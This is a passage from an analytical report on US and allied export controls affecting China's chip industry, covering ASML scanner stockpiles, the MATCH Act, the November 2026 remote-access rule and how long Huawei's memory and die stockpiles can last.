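The Financial Times report on CXMT and YMTC implies that some scanners have no factory to run in yet, so the number in use is probably well below 343. If half of the 179 that CTS believes arrived in 2024 and 2025 are in storage, about 250 are in use, but that fraction is a guess. Factory construction would be a better guide to the number in use, since a scanner needs a cleanroom with a specially stable floor, and satellite pictures can show whether a company has built one.

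Most of the scanners used to make China's best processors, including Huawei's Ascend chips, either arrived before the controls or came second-hand from other countries, according to a Financial Times report summarised by TrendForce. Chinese factories have also been upgrading older scanners to make them more accurate and productive, Tom's Hardware reported.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which aims to end the delay between US export controls and matching Dutch and Japanese ones. The bill would ban exports of immersion DUV scanners to all of China and write restrictions on five named Chinese chip companies into law. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* attributes the bill to Congress's view that the United States, after repeatedly acting first, has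 given the Netherlands and Japan enough time to follow.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), the administration would have 60 days from enactment to identify the most important chokepoints in chipmaking equipment. Allies would have 150 days from enactment to make enough progress towards matching American controls. If they did not, the commerce secretary would have to apply foreign direct product rules to their companies' machines, as BIS did to TSMC's chips for Huawei in 2020. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, a national security waiver would allow more time for talks.

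ASML could in theory defy such a rule, but it buys essential parts from the United States, including the light sources its subsidiary Cymer makes in California. ChinaTalk notes that the American government could cut ASML off from American technology, fine it or even seize assets.

The limits on servicing could matter more than the ban on sales. The Senate version of the bill would restrict exports, servicing and technical support for the facilities it names, according to the office of Senator Ricketts, one of its sponsors (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) that the bill could stop ASML from supplying spare parts and maintenance even for machines it has already delivered. @lithos_graphein finds the servicing cut-off only in the Senate version, whereas ChinaTalk treats servicing as part of both versions and thinks they differ mainly in tone.

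Unlike a ban on sales, a ban on servicing would affect every scanner that Chinese companies already own. It would affect stored scanners first, because ASML's engineers normally install and calibrate new scanners at the customer's factory. CXMT and YMTC could therefore struggle to start up three years' worth of stored machines. Scanners already running would deteriorate gradually, and their owners could take parts from other scanners or train their own engineers.

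### Objections and replies

The Dutch government objects mainly to the US dictating its export controls. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" and that the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls. People's Daily Online is a Chinese state outlet with an interest in the dispute, but Dutch media have reported similar statements. The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also wants allies to agree on controls.

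IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), citing the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

The sponsors reply that the present arrangement punishes American companies for obeying their own government, because China can still buy from allied companies the tools that Applied Materials and Lam Research cannot sell it. FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that supports the bill, adds that the gap let China import hundreds of DUV machines. The sponsors also point to the 150 days and the waiver as proof that diplomacy comes first. CNAS sees a use for the threat because no country wants to be the first to give up the Chinese market, so a common deadline may help governments that privately share the concern. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* is more sceptical and calls the bill's premise "politically ambitious and operationally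 ambiguous".

ASML argues that a ban would help China's toolmakers advance faster. It has an interest in saying so, but Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told the Financial Times much the same. A factory loses money while it gets an unproven machine to work, and it will accept that loss only if it cannot buy a proven one.

China decided to replace foreign scanners long before anyone restricted them. The technical roadmap for its Made in China 2025 plan called for domestic immersion DUV machines before 2025, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. China has missed that target by a wide margin. The Shanghai company Yuliangsheng aims to make 12 DUV machines by the end of 2026. Two people told the Financial Times that the machines use lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells such lenses only to ASML. UBS analysts expect China to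 reach high-volume production of immersion scanners in two to five years.

Three years of stored machines would cover much of that wait. They also give CXMT and YMTC less reason to use poor domestic scanners now, so the stockpile may be delaying the substitution that ASML warns about. Because of the stockpile, a ban on sales would not have its full effect until around 2029, perhaps just as Chinese scanners became good enough to replace ASML's.

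### Where the bill stands

The sponsors of the MATCH Act have attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress wants to pass before the end of 2026, but it may be removed. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, has said that the proposal is too broad, needs changes first and could be delayed until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). On 8 December the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, was travelling to Washington for two days of talks aimed at stopping the act.

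If the bill became law at the end of December, the 150 days would run out at the end of May 2027, almost 14 months after its introduction. At the pace CTS estimates for 2024 and 2025, Chinese companies could receive about 37 more NXT:1980i scanners during the 150 days, provided the Dutch government kept granting licences. Each month of delay in Congress would add seven or eight. The pace in 2026 has probably been slower, given China's smaller share of ASML's sales. But a scanner can take a year or more to arrive after it is ordered, so any orders the bill prompted in April may not show up in ASML's accounts until 2027.

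## Overseas computing reserved before the November 2026 rule

In November 2026, Chinese AI companies tried to reserve time on Nvidia chips in other countries, days before the US government restricted such rentals.

An operator abroad, for example in Malaysia, buys the chips, installs them in its data centre and charges customers to use them. A Chinese company sends its code and data there over the internet and gets back the results, such as a trained model, while the chips stay in the data centre.

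American law had for years allowed Chinese companies to rent AI chips overseas. BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over the internet, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Since November 2023, however, exporters have needed a licence to send AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated in May. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that its own Malaysian subsidiary could not buy without a licence.

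The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated in October 2026 that these rentals could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027 (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*).

### The rush and the rule

Three unnamed people described the rush in The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (12 November 2026). Chinese companies were reportedly rushing because they expected a controversy over the ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of a Singapore cloud company to push Washington into restricting their remote use of advanced chips.

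At about the same time, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people who said the rule was nearly ready. BIS released it on Monday 16 November, though the press release is dated 15 November. It took effect on 19 November, a week after the report of the rush. BIS again skipped advance notice and comment, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

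Companies had much more than a week's warning that a restriction might come. In January, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to close the same gap, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). But the Commerce Department delayed action for a year, even though the Treasury was pressing for it and President Trump had approved it three times, according to an Axios report cited in Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). In an unusual step, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

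The rule's year-long delay may explain why companies were still looking for capacity in November. The rule probably seemed unlikely to arrive within weeks, so they had little reason to hurry until the controversy suddenly made it seem more likely. Some companies may have signed longer leases earlier in the year as a precaution, but there is no public evidence of this.

There is also no figure for how much capacity the companies reserved in November. The Business Times' sources said that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to reserve capacity, that some companies had contacted data-centre operators, and that smaller AI labs were considering similar steps, including approaching large providers in South-east Asia. The sources described no signed contracts. Reports of H20 and H200 buying gave the number of chips ordered, but here it is uncertain whether any orders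 were placed. The sources' accounts are fairly good evidence that companies feared a cut-off, but those companies could have bought almost no extra capacity as a result.

### What needs a licence

The rule restricts computing services indirectly, by restricting the chips they use. According to Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement applies worldwide.

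"Significant" means more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance, which is the sum of the chips' processing scores. An H100 or H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the limit. That many H200s would cost around $20 million at the price Reuters reported in late 2025. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 13 times as many in August 2026, so the limit is low for a company training large models.

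The limit's effect on a small developer is less clear. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as covering computing power that a data centre provides to Chinese "companies", and suggests that operators consider separating those customers from others. Wiley describes it as covering computing power provided to "an entity". A lab that rents 100 chips is well below the limit if it applies to each customer separately. If it applies to all Chinese customers together, the lab could lose access to its chips because a larger Chinese company rents 700 in the same building.

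Operators cannot avoid the limit just by spreading the chips over several sites, because linked data centres that share work count as one. The rule also covers a change of use. If an operator bought chips for European customers and later gives Chinese companies access above the limit, it needs a licence at that point, even if it took no part in the original export.

*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. The exemption could help companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which use AI chips to choose videos and products for their users. It could also be hard to enforce, since the same chips can train a language model.

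A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, unless the recipient is a company headquartered in the United States. Exporters using that exemption must file reports. The requirement affects anyone who reserved space in a South-east Asian data centre that was still waiting for its chips, because a local operator now cannot receive them without a licence, even if it has no Chinese customers.

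### Existing contracts and installed chips

The rule does not exempt existing contracts. A data centre that was already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies before 19 November has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If it carries on without one, it may "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster. A data centre that cannot get a licence in practice has those 90 days to wind down.

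A separate 30-day savings clause covers shipments already on their way, with conditions. The table shows how these provisions apply to the situations a Chinese company could have been in on 19 November. The second and fourth rows are inferences from how the rule treats new shipments and changes of use.

| Capacity on 19 November 2026 | What the rule allows |
|---|---|
| Chips already serving Chinese companies above the limit | Service can continue for 90 days, then needs a licence |
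| Chips installed for other customers, reserved by a Chinese company for later | Licence needed before the change of use, if it exceeds the limit |
| Chips on their way to the data centre | The shipment may qualify for the 30-day savings clause |
| Chips ordered but not yet shipped | Licence needed before export |
| Service to Chinese companies below the limit | No licence needed for the service |

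Reserving capacity in the last week therefore gained a company very little. At best, it got access until mid-February to chips that were already serving Chinese customers. Even this is uncertain, because the 90-day grace period lets a data centre continue "those services", and a lawyer could argue that serving a customer who arrived on 18 November was not one of them. A company that had only signed a contract for service starting in 2027 got no grace period if its use would take the data centre over the limit.

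Some news reports described more generous terms than the law firms' accounts support. Wiley says only that some of those affected have 90 days to comply with certain requirements. CyberScoop wrote that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had 90 days to obtain licences, and Inquisitr wrote that the rule would take effect in 90 days. Under either version, operators could have kept installing chips for Chinese customers through the winter.

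The threat of "future export restrictions" is an indirect way to stop a service. BIS had maintained since 2009 that the service itself was not an export, and the chips had left the United States long before. But an operator that wants to stay in business needs the next generation of Nvidia chips, so the threat of losing them may be enough to make it stop the service. The threat would have less effect on an operator that already has all the chips it expects to need.

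Operators also had reason to worry about their past business, because the rule makes what Morrison Foerster calls "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. In May, BIS had told legitimate operators that, "until further notice", its guidance did not require them to stop using chips they already had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A cautious operator could have read that phrase as a warning that permission might not last, and might now drop its Chinese customers before February.

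The terms could still change. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, four weeks before the 90 days run out.

### What the companies have said

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, gave the clearest public statement, telling investors on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for the company's next models. Chan reported that Lau said companies would have less advanced computing power "no matter when you actually started leasing or building capacities outside of China". If he is right, companies that reserved overseas computing early were protected only briefly.

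Alibaba said the next day that the rule could affect some of its plans to build data centres around the world, and that it was still assessing the consequences. It did not say how much of its computing power was abroad or how much it expected to lose. Alibaba had been spending heavily on AI, and its capital expenditure rose 60% from a year earlier to 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) in the July–September quarter.

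Both companies made these statements when reporting their results, but they had an interest in blaming the rule for any delays that would have happened anyway.

### Anonymous accounts of delays

The evidence on smaller developers comes mostly from unnamed sources. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

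The forecast suggests that Moonshot depends heavily on rented chips. If each release needs the same amount of computing and nothing else delays it, a company that takes twice as long between releases has lost half its computing power. The Institute for Progress estimates that a third of China's computing power will be overseas by the end of 2027, and losing that third would lengthen a six-month gap between releases to nine months. A developer without a large stock of its own chips would be worse off than the average.

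The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported on 26 November that the rule was already delaying new models, including GLM-5.5 from the Chinese developer Z.AI. But it also attributed the delays to new measures by OpenAI and Anthropic against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described the same two pressures, and neither account separates their effects.

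The timing is a reason to doubt that the rule had caused much of the delay by then. It had been in force for only a week, and data centres already serving Chinese companies could continue to do so until February. Some operators may have stopped early, or developers may have postponed training runs they could not finish in 90 days. If neither happened, distillation measures or ordinary technical problems more likely explain delays in November.

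Developers that lose rented chips can switch to Chinese ones, and Lau said all Chinese companies would eventually have to rely on them. The November rule may make that switch harder in the short term, because it also tightened controls on foreign factories and packaging companies that make advanced chips for Chinese designers. The chip designers Biren, Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame responded by pointing to their domestic suppliers, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). But shares in Biren and Iluvatar CoreX fell on 25 November to their lowest since listing.

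### Why a contract is a weaker stockpile than a chip

A Chinese company can keep using the Nvidia chips in its own data centre after a ban, as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent did. A company that rents computing power depends on its supplier to honour the contract, and the US government can forbid the supplier to do so or threaten to cut off the supplier's future chips. If the supplier cancels, the customer may get a refund but won't get the computing power it reserved.

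Reserving early is worth much less if a new rule can cut the contract short. Suppose, with invented figures, that reserving one chip for a year costs $1,000 in deposits and idle time, and that going without it would cost the company $10,000. If the contract would survive a new rule, the reservation is worthwhile when the chance of a rule is above 10%. If the supplier can continue for only 90 days, the reservation saves about $2,500 of the loss, and the threshold rises to 40%. If service has not started when the rule takes effect, the reservation may save nothing, in which case it is not worthwhile however likely the rule is.

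Unlike chips, computing time also can't be stored, so a customer loses any rented hour it doesn't use. The best use of the 90 days is therefore to train as much as possible. Ten thousand chips running until mid-February do about as much work as 2,500 running for a year, and the company can keep the finished model after losing access to the chips. The November rule made this slightly easier by formally removing the AI Diffusion Rule's control on exports of model weights (parameters). However, the company needs to have its data and methods ready to train in that time, and it still needs chips somewhere to run the model for its customers.

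A reservation could let a company resume work sooner if BIS grants licences to some data centres or relaxes the rule, as it did with the H20 three months after stopping sales. Companies without contracts would first have to find a supplier. A reservation is also much cheaper than buying chips, which may be why smaller labs considered it.

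## How long the stockpiles can last

Huawei uses up memory stacks and processor dies as it builds Ascend chips, so dividing the number of each in stock by the number used per month gives the months left. A finished chip in a data centre keeps working after a ban, but its owner falls behind as competitors add more and better chips. "Two years' supply" therefore means two years of production for a chipmaker, but for a company that trains models it may mean how long its chips can keep it competitive.

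### Thirteen million memory stacks

China has an estimated 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, most of them bought from Samsung before the December 2024 deadline. That would equip about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs at eight stacks each. At the 805,000 Ascends a year that Patel and colleagues estimated for 2025, the memory would last about two years.

That estimate needs several corrections. The older 910B takes only four stacks, and it made up most of the 2024 shipments and about 150,000 of those in 2025. Some chips fail during packaging, which usually wastes the memory attached to them. Huawei also had to share the 13 million stacks with other Chinese buyers.

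To account for all of this, the research group Epoch AI assumed that 80% of the stacks went to Huawei and that 80% of packaged chips worked. It then subtracted the memory Huawei had used in late 2024 and in 2025.

| | Millions of stacks |
|---|---|
| Foreign stacks in China | 13.0 |
| Huawei's share (80%) | 10.4 |
| Used in 300,000 working 910Bs and 610,000 working 910Cs | 6.1 |
| Lost in chips that failed during packaging | 1.5 |
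| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 |

After packaging losses, the remaining 2.8 million stacks would make 280,000 more 910Cs, or about five months' output at the 2025 rate.

Small changes to either percentage change this result substantially. If Huawei got 90% of the stacks instead of 80%, it had enough left for 410,000 chips, and if it got 70%, enough for 150,000. There is little evidence on the packaging yield. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025) cites CSIS's industry sources for a figure of 75%. TrendForce describes this as the share of 910Cs that had completed packaging, but it is more likely the share that survived packaging. At 75%, the remaining memory would be enough for about 215,000 chips.

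The total of 13 million is also uncertain because it includes the 7 million stacks that Samsung supposedly shipped around the deadline. If Samsung shipped only 3 million, China had 9 million, and Huawei would have run out before the end of 2025 under Epoch AI's other assumptions. Huawei's output is therefore some evidence for a large stockpile, but it is not independent evidence, because SemiAnalysis published both the stack count and the best-known output estimates and may have used one to estimate the other.

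Bloomberg's sources said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. That puts 2025 output at around 300,000, less than half of SemiAnalysis's estimate of 653,000. If Bloomberg's sources were right, Huawei used far less memory in 2025 than SemiAnalysis's estimate implies and had enough left for about 590,000 more 910Cs, about as many as it planned to make in 2026. Both estimates are consistent with the stock running out around the end of 2026.

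In earlier forecasts, the memory ran out sooner. Huawei estimated in early 2025 that it had a year's supply, according to CSIS's sources. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected a shortage by the end of that year. The stock probably lasted longer partly because Huawei was still getting some foreign memory illegally. Epoch AI estimates that this left enough extra memory in the stockpile for about 150,000 chips in 2026, which would raise the remainder from 280,000 chips' worth to 430,000, but it calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative.

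### The dies from TSMC

Huawei also had a stock of processor dies that TSMC had made for it, apparently without knowing who the real customer was. Patel and colleagues put the number at more than 2.9 million, while officials told CSIS it was 2 million or more. A 910B contains one of these dies and a 910C contains two, so 2.9 million would be enough for 1.45 million 910Cs.

Huawei's reported shipments for 2024 and 2025 contain about 2 million dies, and making them would have taken about 2.5 million, allowing for packaging losses. If CSIS's lower figure is right, TSMC's dies could not have covered both years, and SMIC must have made a substantial share. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026.

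The loss of these dies matters less than the loss of the memory because SMIC could replace the dies. SMIC was on course to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, according to Patel and colleagues, but Huawei did not have enough HBM for them.

The replacement is not as good, however. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, compared with about 665 for those in the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made them smaller because SMIC's process leaves more defects, and a larger die is more likely to contain one. If 70% of SMIC's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, then at the same defect rate about 35% of the 400-square-millimetre dies would work, but only 18% of the 665-square-millimetre ones.

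Huawei had stockpiled enough memory and dies for a similar number of finished chips. Its share of the memory would have equipped 1.3 million 910Cs before packaging losses, and its dies would have made up to 1.45 million. If Huawei already had the dies, it would have known roughly how much memory to buy, though the match may be a coincidence. In 2020, by contrast, Huawei had to write off phone parts because it could not get the other parts it needed to go with them.

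### Chinese memory in 2026

Forecasts of China's 2026 HBM output differed by more than a factor of three. Patel and colleagues expected about 2 million stacks from CXMT, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. AI Frontiers expected about 7 million, if its figure refers to stacks. DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported that CXMT had sent Huawei HBM3 samples and planned to mass-produce it in 2026.

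Chinese HBM production was still small near the end of 2026. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cited two people who told Reuters in October that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. One of them said limited production would begin within two months. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was already making HBM3E in small quantities. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was selling chips with HBM under its own brand, but had not said who made the HBM.

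CXMT has had little commercial reason to expand HBM production quickly. Ordinary memory was in such short supply that the company's operating margin reached about 70% in the first quarter of 2026, according to *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026). A wafer of ordinary memory holds more than three times as much data as a wafer of HBM and earns a higher margin. At the end of 2025, CXMT was using only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM. Wang and colleagues expected that to reach nearly 30,000 by the end of 2026.

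Epoch AI allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing an AI chip, so only wafers started by July 2026 could end up in chips made that year. Based on the wafer figures above, CXMT started about 110,000 HBM wafers between August 2025 and July 2026, if it increased production steadily. Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of the memory dies work and that 70% of the working dies survive stacking, for an overall yield of about 25%. At that yield, with 500 dies per wafer and eight dies per stack, the wafers would produce roughly 1.7 million stacks.

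Epoch AI's own model gives a similar result. It estimates that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, would supply enough HBM for 240,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs, which take four stacks each. Including packaging losses and the memory that other Chinese companies would get, the total is about 1.55 million stacks. Both results are near the 2 million that Patel and colleagues forecast, and less than a quarter of AI Frontiers' 7 million. (If AI Frontiers meant single dies, its forecast was for about 900,000 stacks, which would be too low.) Both are model estimates that rely on SemiAnalysis's wafer figures, and Downing's report suggests that actual production may have been lower.

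### How Huawei nearly doubled its output

Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than in 2025, and fewer than a million without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million for 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected the same number for 2026.

| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
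| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half of these chips do not use HBM. Huawei appears to have equipped the 950PR with something close to the low-power memory used in phones, which CXMT makes in large quantities. The other 750,000 chips use HBM, slightly fewer than Huawei made in 2025. Patel and colleagues were therefore roughly right about HBM but did not expect Huawei to do without it on this scale. They had considered slower memory and judged it unsuitable for running leading models for large numbers of users.

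The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, so it generates text for a single user at about half the speed. Huawei designed it mainly for processing prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic but much less memory traffic, and reserved HBM for chips that generate the answers.

The stockpile supplied the memory for more than half of the HBM-based chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. Without it, Huawei would have made about 1.07 million Ascend chips, of which only 320,000 would have had HBM.

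### What prices suggest

Prices rose sharply as the stock ran down. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) cites Reuters' sources as saying that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,000) for a 950DT card in September, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, three smaller Chinese chip designers, raised their prices by similar amounts. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a broker in Shenzhen who said that the price of a unit of HBM3E had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 within a year. Huawei has asked some customers to find their own HBM.

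These prices are good evidence of an HBM shortage, but they do not show that Huawei had run out of its stockpile of older HBM2E. The price of a 910C board, which uses the stockpiled memory, rose from around 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 110,000, according to TrendForce. The price of the 950PR, which uses no HBM, rose by a larger percentage, from about 60,000 yuan to over 80,000. Ordinary memory had also become much more expensive worldwide, so part of the increase would probably have happened even if Huawei's stockpile had been full.

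Other chip designers are competing for the same memory. Cambricon was aiming to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Even if each took only four stacks, they would need 2 million stacks, more than China's estimated production for the year. Popa reports that Cambricon's latest sales fell short of expectations as chip supplies tightened.

### How fast installed chips lose ground

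Suppose a country has 10% of the world's AI computing capacity and can't add any more. If the world total grows 2.5-fold in a year, the country's share falls to 4%. In general,

share after t years = starting share ÷ gᵗ

where g is the number of times the world total multiplies each year.

The figure of 2.5 comes from You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, and describes growth in the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, not of all the chips in use. The two growth rates converge if sales keep growing at a steady pace, but they can differ for years. Epoch AI estimates that the world's installed stock tripled in 2025. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold for the latest year measured. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, largely because newer chips do that work much better.

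| Annual growth in the world total | Share after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 4.0% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 2.6-fold (installed computing power) | 3.8% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 3-fold (installed stock in 2025) | 3.3% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 4.6-fold (capacity for running agents) | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

A starting share of 10% is realistic for China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up there, and 72% in the United States.

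China can also add to its stock. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the stock at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 880,000 more in 2026. With only that addition, a 10% share would fall to about 5% in a year of 2.6-fold growth, compared with 3.8% if China added nothing. To stay at 10%, China would have to add about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in a year, about five times Huawei's estimated 2026 output.

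Breakdowns matter much less than growth elsewhere. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a paper from Meta, reports that faulty processors and memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. If each fault had destroyed a chip, which is unlikely, Meta would have lost chips at a rate of about 9% a year. A stock shrinking at that rate would still have three-quarters of its chips after three years. Failures at that rate would lower the one-year share in the example from 3.8% to 3.5%.

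American cloud companies generally write off their servers over five or six years. On that schedule, the A800s and H800s that Chinese companies bought in 2023 would last until 2028 or 2029. Chips can keep working after they are written off, and an owner who cannot buy replacements has good reason to keep using them. That owner may struggle to get repairs from Nvidia. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing banned Nvidia chips, with one repairing up to 500 a month.

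### What companies said about their reserves

Several Chinese companies told investors or reporters how long their chips would last. Later events only partly show whether they were right, because the companies kept buying whatever chips they still could.

| Company and date | What it said | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu, November 2023 | Its reserve would let it keep improving its Ernie models for one to two years | It released Ernie 4.5 in March 2025 and Ernie 5.0 in November 2025 |
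| 01.AI, November 2023 | It had enough chips for about 18 months | It gave up training very large models in January 2025 |
| Tencent, November 2023 | It had enough for at least a couple more generations of its Hunyuan model | It released new versions, and also bought H20s |
| Tencent, May 2025 | It had enough high-end chips to train a few more generations | It cut its investment plans that November because of chip supply |

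Baidu's statement is the best supported, since the company released a major model at the end of the period it named. But Baidu also designs its own Kunlun chips and announced a cluster of 30,000 of them in April 2025, so it did not have to rely on its Nvidia reserve alone. 01.AI, a start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, stopped training its largest models four months before its reserve was due to run out. The cost of competing with much bigger companies explains that decision at least as well as a lack of chips.

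Tencent's statements are hard to prove wrong, because a "generation" of models can be any size. A company can always train another model on the chips it has, but that model may not keep up with competitors, and Tencent did not promise that it would. Tencent also had an interest in reassuring shareholders. Its president, Martin Lau, sounded much less comfortable when the United States restricted overseas computing in November 2026.

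The "year's supply" of H20s that Nikkei Asia's source described in early 2025 must have meant chips for planned expansion. Nvidia delivered enough before the ban to cover four or five months at most, yet in August 2025, four months after the ban, Tencent said it still had enough chips for training and several options for running its models. Running out of the supply would stop a company from growing, but its existing services would keep running.

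Eugene Lee, a Hong Kong engineer, told Nikkei Asia that Chinese developers would struggle to train advanced models if their "existing inventories" of H100s and H800s were depleted. His concern is reasonable for spare chips in storage, but installed chips are more likely to become too few for developers' needs than to disappear.

### More work from the same chips

A company can make a fixed stock of chips last longer by using it more efficiently. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips in around two months, using about 2.8 million chip-hours, excluding failed experiments. In principle, 100,000 such chips could supply those hours in little more than a day, although spreading one training run over so many would be very hard. Chinese companies therefore had enough chips to train many models of that size, but were short of chips for training much larger models and serving large numbers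 of users.

Better software can also make chips run models much faster. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one program and 9,228 with another. But competitors can usually adopt the same improvements, so a fixed stock can do more while its owner's share of the world's capacity keeps falling at nearly the same rate.

In May 2025 Lau told investors that Tencent could get good results from smaller training clusters, improve its software and run smaller models. He also said that advertising and content recommendation would get chips first because they bring in revenue immediately. In 2023 he had already talked about running models on less powerful chips to save the best ones for training.

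That division of labour suits China because its domestic chips are weakest in training. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a single training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. The stock of H800s and H100s therefore matters more than its share of China's computing power suggests.

Running models also takes up most of the capacity. ChinaTalk's demand-based estimate starts from a minimum of about 558,000 H100-equivalents, of which 128,000 are for training. ChinaTalk raises this to 2.8 million by assuming that China's chips are 20% utilised overall, because many are in transit, in reserve or idle between jobs. If that is right, companies could in theory do five times as much work with the chips they have. At 40% utilisation, the stock would be half as large and companies could do 2.5 times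 as much work with it.

Growing use could absorb even that reserve fairly quickly. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that worldwide demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If the workload tripled every year, a fivefold reserve would last about 18 months. In practice, the spare capacity would run out sooner, because no company could use every chip all the time.

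### A bridge to domestic supply or a delayed shortage

On an optimistic view, China's stockpile only has to last until domestic production takes over. This seems to have happened with processor dies, since SMIC was ready before the TSMC dies ran out. Investors expect something similar for whole chips. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* quotes an investment director in Shanghai on market expectations that monthly capacity for the Ascend 950 and 960 could rise from tens of thousands to more than 100,000, or to several hundred thousand. Reaching 100,000 would be a modest increase, since Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 already averages about 89,000 Ascend 950s a month. Making several hundred thousand a month would take far more HBM than China can produce, unless most of the chips didn't use it.

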